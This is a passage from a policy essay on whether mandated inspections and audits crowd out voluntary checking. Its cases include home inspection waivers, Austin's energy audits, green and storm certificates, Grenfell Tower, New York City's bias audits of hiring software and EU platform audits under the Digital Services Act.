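| Typical | 50% | $260,000 | +$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worried | 80% | $236,000 | −$14,000 | $16,000 |

The worried seller's house is the only one for which a survey is worth $12,000, but that seller would lose money by commissioning one. The confident seller pays for a survey that has almost no use except to get a better price. An AI developer could be in the worried seller's position if it had to report any dangerous ability it discovered but did not have to test for one.

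Sellers would investigate more if they were allowed to conceal bad news. But in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model they would never tell buyers about the water, so nobody would drain it, and a duty to disclose still does better. Allowing concealment can do better if sellers can make repairs before the sale, or if buyers can act on a suspicion, for example by treating a whole house for termites. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a similar conclusion about manufacturers. Firms that may keep quiet about bad findings learn more about the risks of their products, and this could outweigh what consumers lose by not being told.

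Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a compromise in which the seller has to reveal the findings only after both sides have signed the contract. Unfavorable findings would then no longer lower that seller's price, and the buyer would still learn about them and could arrange the repair.

A compulsory survey would take away the worried seller's choice of whether to get one, but it would also force the confident seller to spend $12,000 for a $2,000 benefit. The law can instead protect the buyer's chance to inspect, since a buyer gains from finding a fault before paying.

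### Ten days to test for lead

The federal lead-paint rule gives buyers ten days to inspect for lead, though they may waive this period. The rule covers homes built before 1978, and sellers who ignore it risk fines and liability for damages, according to *Mandatory Disclosures in Ohio Residential Property Sales*, a legal guide. A seller who has never tested may have nothing to disclose, so the buyer's test could be the home's first.

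It is unclear how many buyers use the ten days. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because a waiver does not show why the buyer declined. A buyer who plans to strip out the old paint anyway may sensibly save the cost of a test. Another may badly want a test but fear losing the house to a rival. The option does little to protect the second buyer, because a seller with several offers can still choose one that comes with a waiver.

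### How bidding makes buyers give up inspections

American home buyers commonly make offers that let them withdraw if an inspection goes badly. Agents reported that 21% of buyers gave up this protection in September 2025, compared with 17% a year earlier, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Buyer Seller Agreements to Waive Inspections Catch the Attention of State Governments*. Some of these buyers may still have had an inspection, but they could not use it to withdraw.

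Suppose two people offer the same price for a house. The seller would prefer an offer without an inspection because it is less likely to fall through or lead to haggling. Either buyer would gain $30,000 on average by buying the house with an inspection, but only $22,000 without one, because they might miss an expensive fault. If both buyers ask for an inspection, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of getting the house. The table shows one buyer's average gain.

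| This buyer's offer | Rival keeps the inspection | Rival waives it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the inspection | $15,000 | $0 |
| Waives it | $22,000 | $11,000 |

Waiving the inspection is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both buyers waive. Each still has a 50% chance of getting the house, but now expects to gain $11,000 instead of $15,000. A right to inspect would not help them, because both already have it and are competing by promising not to use it.

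In principle, buyers could offer more money instead of waiving the inspection. The inspection is worth $8,000 to the winner, so a seller who would allow one for an extra $5,000 should be able to reach a deal. This may not work if buyers have already borrowed as much as they can, or if they underestimate the chance of a hidden fault. It also may not work if the seller knows the roof is about to fail and would refuse any realistic sum to allow an inspection. Buyers can't easily distinguish that seller from one who just wants a quick sale.

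A ban on waivers would therefore help some buyers, but probably by less than the table implies. Buyers who can't compete by waiving may compete harder on price, which would pass part of the benefit to sellers. New York's association of real estate agents opposed a bill to restrict waivers because it would remove one way for buyers with less money to compete. That objection is fair, but these buyers are also the least able to afford a new roof after they move in.

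### The Massachusetts rule

Massachusetts has gone further than the federal lead-paint rule by restricting what a seller may accept. Inspections are especially important there. In 2004 Lefcoe listed it as one of only four states where sellers did not have to disclose even serious hidden defects they knew about.

Home inspectors' associations in Massachusetts and New York persuaded legislators to introduce bills that would guarantee buyers the option of an inspection without making it compulsory (Working RE, *Buyer Beware*). Massachusetts adopted the main provisions in its Affordable Homes Act of 2024. Under the detailed rule, which applies to sales after 15 October 2025, sellers and their agents may not make a sale depend on the buyer giving up an inspection, and a seller may not accept an offer after learning that the buyer intends to give one up (Massachusetts Executive Office of Housing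 and Livable Communities, *Healey-Driscoll Administration Implements New Policy Protecting Homebuyers’ Inspection Rights*, 2025).

The ban on accepting offers that waive inspection matters more for bidding. If the state had only stopped sellers from demanding a waiver, anxious buyers could still have volunteered one to win the house. Under the actual rule, announcing a waiver should disqualify the buyer's offer.

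In Massachusetts, a home's buyer and seller must both sign a disclosure form no later than the day they sign their first written contract. Under the state's *Massachusetts Mandatory Residential Home Inspection Disclosure*, the buyer may choose any licensed home inspector and has a "reasonable period of time" after signing the contract to withdraw if the inspection results are unsatisfactory. A seller or agent acting in the course of business who fails to provide the form violates the state's consumer protection law.

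The rule covers homes with one to four units, including condominiums and co-ops, according to Gustafson, who was president of the Massachusetts Association of Realtors in 2025. It exempts auctions, foreclosure sales, sales to relatives, and some transfers between former spouses or for estate planning. A builder may also sell a new home without offering an inspection if the buyer signs before the home is substantially complete and receives a written warranty of at least a year.

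Buyers can still skip an inspection once they have a contract, as long as neither the seller nor the agent influenced the decision. The parties may also agree on a time limit for the inspection and on how much repairs must cost before the buyer can withdraw. Both limits must be reasonable, and much depends on how strictly the state interprets that word. A buyer who agrees to withdraw only over repairs costing more than $50,000 has kept the inspection but given up much of its value. Buyers may therefore start competing by offering higher thresholds. Others may hint privately that they won't inspect, which would be hard for the state to prove.

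The rule does not require an inspection, so it gives buyers no official minimum to settle for. However, state standards require a licensed inspector to examine certain parts of the house, including the roof, structure, wiring, plumbing and heating, according to a Commonwealth of Massachusetts course outline for estate agents. The inspector does not have to estimate how long the roof will last or look at anything underground. Buyers can pay separately for other checks, such as a radon test or septic tank inspection.

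It is not yet clear whether the rule has led more Massachusetts buyers to get inspections. Gustafson expected a limited effect because offers that included inspections were already becoming more common and buyers could still compete on price or closing date. Sellers had been losing bargaining power for much of 2025, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Mass Homebuyers Are Gaining Power*, so inspections might have increased without the rule.

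Inspectors may well notice more bookings, but their accounts are anecdotes from people with an interest in the rule's success. The American Society of Home Inspectors' *Saying Hello to Home Inspections* describes how inspectors supplied testimony and materials to the legislators who considered the rule. A better test would compare inspection rates in Massachusetts towns with those just across the state border, before and after October 2025. It would also need to record how often buyers withdrew or negotiated a lower price, because sellers could comply with the rule while agreeing to terms that let buyers do little with the inspector's findings.

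## Building codes, energy audits and certification above the code

A building code sets minimum standards for new construction in areas such as strength, wiring, insulation and fire safety, whereas a home inspector examines a finished house. American states and towns adopt their own codes, mostly based on models written by the International Code Council, a private standards body. A local official reviews the builder's plans, inspects the work at set stages and decides whether people may move in.

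This official inspection is the compliance floor. Builders can also seek voluntary certificates that go beyond it, such as LEED for environmentally sound buildings and FORTIFIED for homes that can withstand storms. A builder who wants one pays for better work and for someone to check it.

### Austin's compulsory energy audit

Building codes do little for existing houses, so some cities require an energy audit when a house is sold. Austin, Texas, has done this since June 2009 for homes at least ten years old. A certified technician spends about an hour examining the windows, attic insulation, air ducts, and heating and cooling, and charges the seller $100 to $300. The technician must send the results to the city's electricity company, which publishes them, so a seller cannot hide a bad report. On most American disclosure forms, sellers have to report only what they already know about the house,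 whereas sellers in Austin must have it inspected.

*Effects of Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets* (Myers, Puller and West, 2019) compares homes in Austin with homes just outside the city limits. Agents sold both groups through the same listing service, and the same company supplied their electricity. The paper measures efficiency by ranking each home's electricity use per square foot before the disclosure rule against that of homes built in the same year.

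After 2009, efficient homes gained value relative to inefficient ones in Austin but not outside it. A rise of ten percentage points in the efficiency ranking added about 0.8% to a home's price, or roughly $2,000, for expected savings of about $153 a year. Newer homes in Austin, which the rule did not cover, showed a much smaller and statistically unclear effect, so the audits probably caused most of the change. *How Does Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure Affect Housing Prices?* (Cassidy 2023) found that disclosure raised the price of efficient features that buyers seldom notice, but not of features they can usually see. The result may not hold everywhere. Myers and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which compulsory energy certificates did not strengthen the link between efficiency and price.

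The rule also led people to improve their homes. The electricity company pays rebates for work such as new insulation, and the average rebate to sellers in the two years before a sale rose by $13, or 31%. The average is low because 94% of sellers received no rebate and the rebates were much smaller than what owners spent on the work. Buyers' rebates from the programme that the audit report recommends rose by 37%. The researchers could not tell whether energy use fell.

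Austin hardly enforced the rule. Sellers who ignored it risked a fine of $500 to $2,000, but the city had taken only one case to court. About 60% of sales in Austin included an audit, compared with about 15% outside the city, where audits were voluntary. If 15% of Austin's sellers would also have volunteered, the rule added three audits for each one that would have happened anyway. Those volunteers had little room to cut back, since they would have bought the same one-hour audit that the rule required. The study did not count more thorough energy assessments, so it could have missed a decline in them.

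### Why owners of efficient homes did not volunteer

The older disclosure result implies that nearly all owners should have volunteered an audit, starting with those whose homes were most efficient. This assumes that owners know how efficient their homes are.

An owner's expected gain from an audit depends on whether the owner already knows how efficient the home is. After the rule, the most efficient home in the ranking gained about $19,000 relative to the least efficient. Suppose buyers pay an average price for a home without an audit. An owner who knows that the home is in the top tenth can expect to gain about $8,500 from a $200 audit. An owner who doesn't know where the home ranks is as likely to get a bad result as a good one, and so can expect to lose the $200. If most owners are in this second position, buyers have no reason to assume that a home without an audit is inefficient, and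 the chain of disclosures never starts.

Sellers in Austin behaved much as this predicts. Owners of the most efficient tenth of homes were less than five percentage points more likely to get an audit than owners of the least efficient tenth. The difference was similarly small outside the city, where no rule could have influenced it.

Myers and colleagues considered other explanations. Estate agents knew about the rule, and few arranged audits for all of their sales or for none. Buyers do not seem to have asked for the audits, because most sellers got one within days of hiring an agent, before any buyer had seen the home.

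Sellers might also have known their homes' efficiency but differed in how inconvenient an audit would be for them. In a simulation, if the effective cost of an audit, including inconvenience, had been the same for every seller, at most 54% could have known how efficient their homes were. For all of them to have known, that cost would have needed a standard deviation of about $11,400 across sellers. So much variation is hard to believe for an hour's visit from a technician, especially when sellers are already showing their homes to strangers.

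The evidence that sellers didn't know how efficient their homes were is good but indirect. The ranking is based on electricity use, which depends partly on how people live, so it is imprecise and would hide some of the link between efficiency and audits. Some sellers must also have known something about their homes, because they improved them before the sale.

When sellers don't know how energy-efficient their homes are, buyers can infer little from a seller's choice to have an audit, so a mandate does little damage to that signal. It also produces information that neither buyers nor sellers had. By contrast, managers of the British companies that kept their audits after 2004 presumably had a fair idea of their companies' finances. Myers and colleagues suggest that their argument could extend to large organisations, which research has found to be unaware of many of their own qualities.

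### Green certificates in California

Austin required private sellers to get audits, whereas the Californian cities that Simcoe and Toffel studied required certification only for their own buildings. Private developers in those cities then sought certification too. The estimated 30% rise in private registrations is a yearly gain of 2.1 registrations divided by an average total of 7.4 for the whole eight-year period, so a city that had its rule for several years would have ended up more than 30% ahead.

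Simcoe and Toffel tested several explanations for the rise, and the evidence fits better with developers and professionals each waiting for the other than with publicity or price competition. More professionals led to more private projects, and each additional private project led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. If the rules had worked through publicity, they should have had more effect in cities with many environmentally minded residents, but they did not. Nor was the effect greatest in small cities, where suppliers had faced less competition, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making suppliers compete on price.

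The rules may also have tied this new profession to one test. Most specified LEED, although the federal Energy Star label was an alternative. Simcoe and Toffel do not know whether the cities chose the better standard. LEED awards points mainly for design features, such as bicycle racks and the clean-up of polluted land, rather than for measured energy use. A study of 121 certified buildings found that they used 25 to 30% less energy than comparable ones, but the owners volunteered their data, and those with disappointing bills may have been less willing to take part.

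The data end in 2008, partly because California began to regulate private green building more heavily in 2009. They cannot show whether developers kept seeking certificates once the law set a minimum for their own buildings.

### Do builders stop at the threshold?

LEED has four levels: certified, silver, gold and platinum. A developer whose building has just enough points for gold gets no recognition for additional points until the building reaches platinum. Simcoe and Toffel did not test whether such cutoffs discourage builders from making further improvements.

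Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, found that the scores of LEED buildings cluster just above the threshold for each certification level. They conclude that builders add features to reach the next level, partly for its marketing value.

A cluster could also include builders who would have done more without the threshold. Suppose gold requires 60 points. A developer heading for 57 might add three points to reach it, while one heading for 66 might drop six. A shortage of buildings just below 60 would be evidence that developers added points, and a shortage in the middle sixties would be evidence that they dropped them. Matisoff and colleagues found a shift from just below the thresholds to just above them, so the levels did lead some builders to do more. Ruling out that others did less is harder, because nobody can observe the buildings they would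 otherwise have designed.

A developer who passes one threshold in a voluntary certification scheme can aim for the next, but a building code usually has only one pass mark, so a builder needs some other reason to exceed it.

### Storm certificates under weak and strong codes

The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), a research body backed by insurers, runs FORTIFIED. At the basic level, roofers seal the joints in the roof deck, so less rain gets in if the shingles blow off, and use nails that grip the wood more firmly. The higher levels also cover other parts of the house. A trained evaluator must inspect the house at several points during construction, according to the University of Alabama's Center for Risk and Insurance Research.

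If strong codes crowd out certificates, certificates should be most common where codes are weak, and at first sight they are. In 2023 more than 80% of FORTIFIED homes were in Alabama, according to IBHS's *Alabama leads nation in homes designated to reduce severe weather damage* (2023). Building Design + Construction reported that Alabama had no mandatory statewide code in 2021, and the state came 17th of 18 coastal states in a 2024 IBHS ranking covered by CLM, an insurance claims organisation. Florida, which came second, has a code that closely resembles FORTIFIED, so a certificate adds less there and a homeowner without one may lose little protection.

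However, Alabama also strongly encourages certification by offering grants of up to $10,000 for stronger roofs and requiring insurers to give discounts to certified homes. In coastal Baldwin County, 15 local boards require new homes to meet the basic standard, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally’s Winds* (2020). Many of Alabama's certificates are therefore poor evidence of what owners do voluntarily under a weak code.

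Louisiana is a counterexample. It had the fifth-best code in the 2024 ranking, but its FORTIFIED homes increased from about 1,000 to nearly 10,000 in 18 months, helped by grants (Biz New Orleans, *IBHS Expands FORTIFIED Footprint in Louisiana*). A strong code does not prevent certification when someone helps pay for it. A proper test would compare places with different codes but the same grants and discounts.

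The grants seem to have built up a specialised contracting trade, much as the green building rules did in California. In *Testimony on the Future of Housing*, Powell (2025) told a Senate committee that contractors who had bid for grant-funded work in Alabama later sold FORTIFIED construction outside the programme. The state had paid for 8,700 retrofits by July 2025, according to slides in Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Wildfire mitigation and resiliency standards work group* (2025). That is only about a sixth of the 50,000 certified homes in Alabama reported in Gulf Coast Media's *50,000 homes receive FORTIFIED status in Alabama*.

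Alabama's insurance discounts give owners less reason to go beyond the basic level than to reach it. A home with a fairly new roof gets at least 35% off the wind part of its premium at the basic level, 45% at silver and 50% at gold. Silver and gold together add only 15 percentage points, so an owner interested mainly in the discount might reasonably improve only the roof.

Hurricane Sally, which hit the Alabama coast in September 2020, allowed a rare comparison between two ways of checking the same standard. University of Alabama researchers studied insurance claims from 7,417 certified homes, 7,685 uncertified homes built to a matching local code, and 25,093 conventional homes (Alabama Department of Insurance, *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows*, 2025). The full report, *Fortified Performance in Hurricane Sally* (Alabama Department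 of Insurance and Center for Risk and Insurance Research, 2025), found that the certified homes did substantially better than the uncertified homes built to the same requirements.

The private evaluators may have caught bad work that official inspectors missed. *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (Center for Risk and Insurance Research, 2026) suggests that this private enforcement has value of its own. But more careful builders may have been more likely to seek the certificate, and the insurance department that commissioned the study runs the grant programme. If the evaluators did make the difference, a town that copied FORTIFIED into its code could leave homes worse protected, because builders might then stop paying for the certificate.

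### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the building with flammable insulation and, over it, panels with a flammable plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains how these materials got past official and commercial checks.

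In England, the official check is called building control. Since the 1980s, developers had generally been able to choose between the local council and a private inspector, who competed for the work. Grenfell's inspectors worked for the council, Kensington and Chelsea. The inquiry found that they did not properly examine the design or the choice of materials, yet the council certified the finished work. It also concluded that competition for customers conflicted with inspectors' duty to the public. NHBC, a large private provider of building control, had not wanted to upset its customers by revealing how widely they were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

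The commercial checks had a similar weakness, because manufacturers paid to have their own products tested and certified. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, failed a large fire test in early 2014. It passed a second test after fire-resistant boards were added at a critical point, but the laboratory's report did not mention the boards. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld results showing that they burned much worse when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell. The inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers, but also found that the body certifying the panels had been too willing to accommodate its customers. Companies that choose their own auditors can put the same pressure on them.

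Most of this was a failure of the checks rather than crowding out. The council was supposed to catch dangerous cladding and did not. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that someone would have examined the cladding more carefully without building control.

The closest evidence concerns Harley, the cladding contractor. The inquiry found that Harley paid too little attention to fire safety, apparently because it thought others on the project, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. Such reliance could displace a private check. But Harley also relied on other private firms, including Exova, a fire engineer that never finished its fire safety strategy for the refurbished building. Without building control, Harley might have relied more on those firms, or on the manufacturers' misleading certificates.

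The two problems need different remedies. Better inspectors would catch more faults, but they would also give contractors more reason to leave safety to the inspectors. To prevent that, the law has to keep designers and builders responsible for their own work, even when inspectors check it.

Parliament acted on both before the inquiry finished. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new regulator checks high-rise residential buildings, so developers can no longer choose who checks them. Designers and contractors also have explicit legal duties to make sure their work complies with the regulations.

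In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. The inquiry had recommended a single construction regulator that would also certify products, and expected the regulator's certificates to become the leading ones in the market. The government agreed to create the regulator but not to let it issue certificates, arguing that doing both jobs would give it a conflict of interest. Private certificates will therefore remain important. The inquiry also recommended that each certificate include all the test results behind it, which would help buyers recognise a shallow or selective test.

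In 2025 the government set up a panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should carry out building control. In January 2026 it made the high-rise regulator a separate body, as a step towards the single regulator. Stricter checks have also been slow. In 2025 approvals for high-rise projects often took far longer than the 12-week target, partly because the regulator was short of specialists.

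## Hiring algorithms in New York and online platforms in the European Union

New York City began enforcing mandatory bias audits of hiring software in July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial systems, and algorithm auditing was still a new field with no agreed methods. The European Union soon required yearly audits of the largest online platforms and gave outside researchers a right to the platforms' data.

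### The calculation New York requires

Many employers use software to rank job applicants or decide who gets an interview. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool for jobs in New York City only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day.

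The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and then divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

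American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so under this law an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the audit is on its website. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

Comparing how many men and women score above the median can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

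The calculation does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. It also does not measure whether the tool picks people who would do the job well, or what recruiters do with its recommendations. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or nothing about its own hiring.

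Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had resembled the others, the figure would have been 28%. Some auditors without enough real data used invented applicants with random scores, which do not measure how the tool treats people.

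Auditors may do more than New York City's law requires. But Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave it to auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can therefore comply with little more than a table of ratios.

### Few audits on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

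These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and two employers with identical software can decide differently. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

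Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That choice may be rational, because the city's fine comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while posting a poor ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

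Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' result, although the two look very different. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine below 0.8 could have been spread across most of the reports. Neither study can show what the unposted audits contain.

The duty to publish could discourage employers from testing at all. An employer that suspects its tool is biased is like a house seller who has to disclose a bad survey but can avoid commissioning one. If such an employer used to test its software privately, Local Law 144 might lead it to stop, or to claim an exemption. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Not using a tool avoids both the audit and any bias in the tool, but the recruiters who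 replace it may be biased too.

### Whether clients cut their audits down

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law in the second half of 2023. Their paper, *Auditing Work*, reports no case of a client reducing a wider audit to the required calculation. Auditors should have noticed if employers had been buying broad audits and switched to the legal minimum.

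They did find signs of the opposite. Several interviewees sold extra services alongside the audit, such as ethics training and help with managing data, and two said this work paid better than the audits. One interviewee told clients that the law was a "golden opportunity to change things in your organization". Five of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found online came from software vendors, although the law does not require vendors to have one. A vendor may want an audit to reassure its customers, much as the Californian developers sought green certificates that no rule required.

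This is weak evidence that the law led to deeper audits. The interviewees had a commercial interest in presenting the law as the start of a larger project, and the interviews took place within six months of it taking effect. The interview themes covered auditors' methods and relationships with clients, but not what those clients had bought before. Groves and colleagues also found some interviewees through posted audits, so they were less likely to reach auditors who no longer got broader work.

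Groves and colleagues say that some of the posted documents contain only the required ratios, while others examine how the company manages its algorithms. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit measured bias only for the groups the law lists. Auditors seem to have added material on company procedures more readily than tests for other kinds of discrimination.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their auditing company, Eticas, that adapts its broader auditing method to the minimum requirements of Local Law 144. The software makes a narrow audit easier to buy. This would crowd out deeper evaluation if the buyers would otherwise have paid for the broader audit, but many of them may never have considered an audit before.

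Some hiring tools were audited before the law required it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, cites Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' 2021 audit of a candidate-screening tool. To measure crowding out, researchers would need to know how many employers and vendors had commissioned such audits, what the audits covered and whether they continued after the law. The posted audits don't show this because they only began with the law. They are also an incomplete record of what happened afterwards. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report for 2024. Almost all of those 13 used the same auditor and type of data in both years, so there is little sign that audits grew deeper with practice.

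### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

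*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 possible problems concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Both write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They note that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits. These employers had at least tried to comply, so the findings don't cover the much larger number that had posted none.

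The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included stronger reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Rejected applicants are unlikely to know that an employer should have posted an audit, so relying on complaints leaves the main gap in enforcement unaddressed.

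New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and similar software affect employees. The department has become more aggressive in its general enforcement under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring tools.

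Local Law 144 will remain a poor test of crowding out until more employers obey it. An employer that can ignore the law's minimum without much risk has no need to give up a better audit to pay for the required one. Few audits have been posted, which shows that the law has had limited reach, but we can infer little from this about how employers would respond to a minimum they could not avoid.

Connecticut may be a useful comparison. From October 2027, its employers will have to tell applicants and employees about automated tools but will not need an audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily and well. If researchers counted voluntary audits there before the rule takes effect, they would have the baseline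 that New York lacks.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and other risks. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of these services must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the Act. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the report must include recommendations, and the company must then explain what it will do about them.

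According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audit reports, people had long questioned whether platforms' reports about themselves were reliable and had called for a way to verify them. This suggests that outside verification was scarce before the DSA and that Article 37 mostly added to it.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors gave negative opinions on all of the 19 services except Wikipedia, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact, a magazine published by the accounting firm KPMG. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, one positive opinion with comments for Snapchat, and one fully positive opinion for Stripchat, a pornographic site. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports.

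Auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. But a "negative" verdict can mean anything from a few specific failings to a general failure to comply. When almost every service gets the same overall verdict, outsiders have to read the findings on each obligation to tell careful platforms from careless ones.

Many of those findings concern procedures. In the second round, platforms most often failed the obligation to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found a negative opinion on this point in 43% of the reports. This obligation matters to users, but an auditor can check it far more easily than whether a recommendation system harms teenagers. The reports also varied widely in how deeply they tested recommendation systems.

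Platforms can influence the standard as well. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks in the first reports came from the platforms. If the law requires a timely reply and a platform defines timely as two weeks, an auditor who accepts that benchmark will check only whether replies arrive within two weeks. American auditors narrowed their opinions in a similar way in the 1930s.

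Auditors also refused to give an opinion on some obligations, as KPMG (2025) noted in its review of the first round. The overall counts do not show these refusals. For example, a platform can receive a negative overall opinion because it was slow to answer users, while the auditor gives no opinion on a more dangerous matter.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was more forthright than most. Its criticisms covered some obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). BDO may have been gentler on particular points, but it must also have given X a negative opinion, because by Compact's count only Snapchat and Stripchat did better. Other auditors will still have noticed that a critical report can lose them a client. Google, by contrast,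 kept EY for its second audit.

### Researchers' right to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers choose what to examine. They can decline to use this right, as a home buyer can decline an inspection, but unlike the buyer they have no money at stake in the result. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as a large collection of posts. For data that is not public, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers".

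Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks", meaning serious harms that a platform could cause or spread across the EU. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research institution. Unlike an auditor, they do not depend on the platform for income, so X could not have replaced them as it replaced FTI.

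The route to non-public data opened at the end of October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the application portal launched, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team explains that its application failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence and data security. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the process, so other applicants could easily make the same mistakes.

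By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for platform data, but none had obtained any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 19 May, the European Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help get the first requests under way (European Commission, 2026).

The rules allow for part of this delay. A regulator has about 80 working days to respond to an application. The platform can then ask for changes, which may take another 30 days, and for mediation, which may take 65 more. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the maximum at 175 working days, or almost nine months. A request filed on the first day could therefore still have been pending in May without exceeding the limit. A researcher studying an election could receive the data long after the vote.

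| | Yearly audit | Access to public data | Access to non-public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The platform | Researchers apply to the platform | A national regulator approves researchers |
| Who chooses the question | The law, with some benchmarks set by the platform | The researcher | The researcher, with the regulator's approval |
| Who pays | The platform | The researcher's funders | The researcher's funders |
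| Early results | 40 published reports in two rounds | Some access since 2023, with many obstacles | No access by 20 May 2026 |

The right to public data has existed since 2023 but has not worked smoothly either. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that in the first year, researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The Commission found that X had restricted researchers' access to public data by applying restrictive eligibility rules, delaying its reviews, setting tight quotas and blocking automated collection of posts. The decision also covered breaches unrelated to researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under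 the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms cannot use high prices to restrict research or forbid automated collection in their contracts. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the problems with data access.

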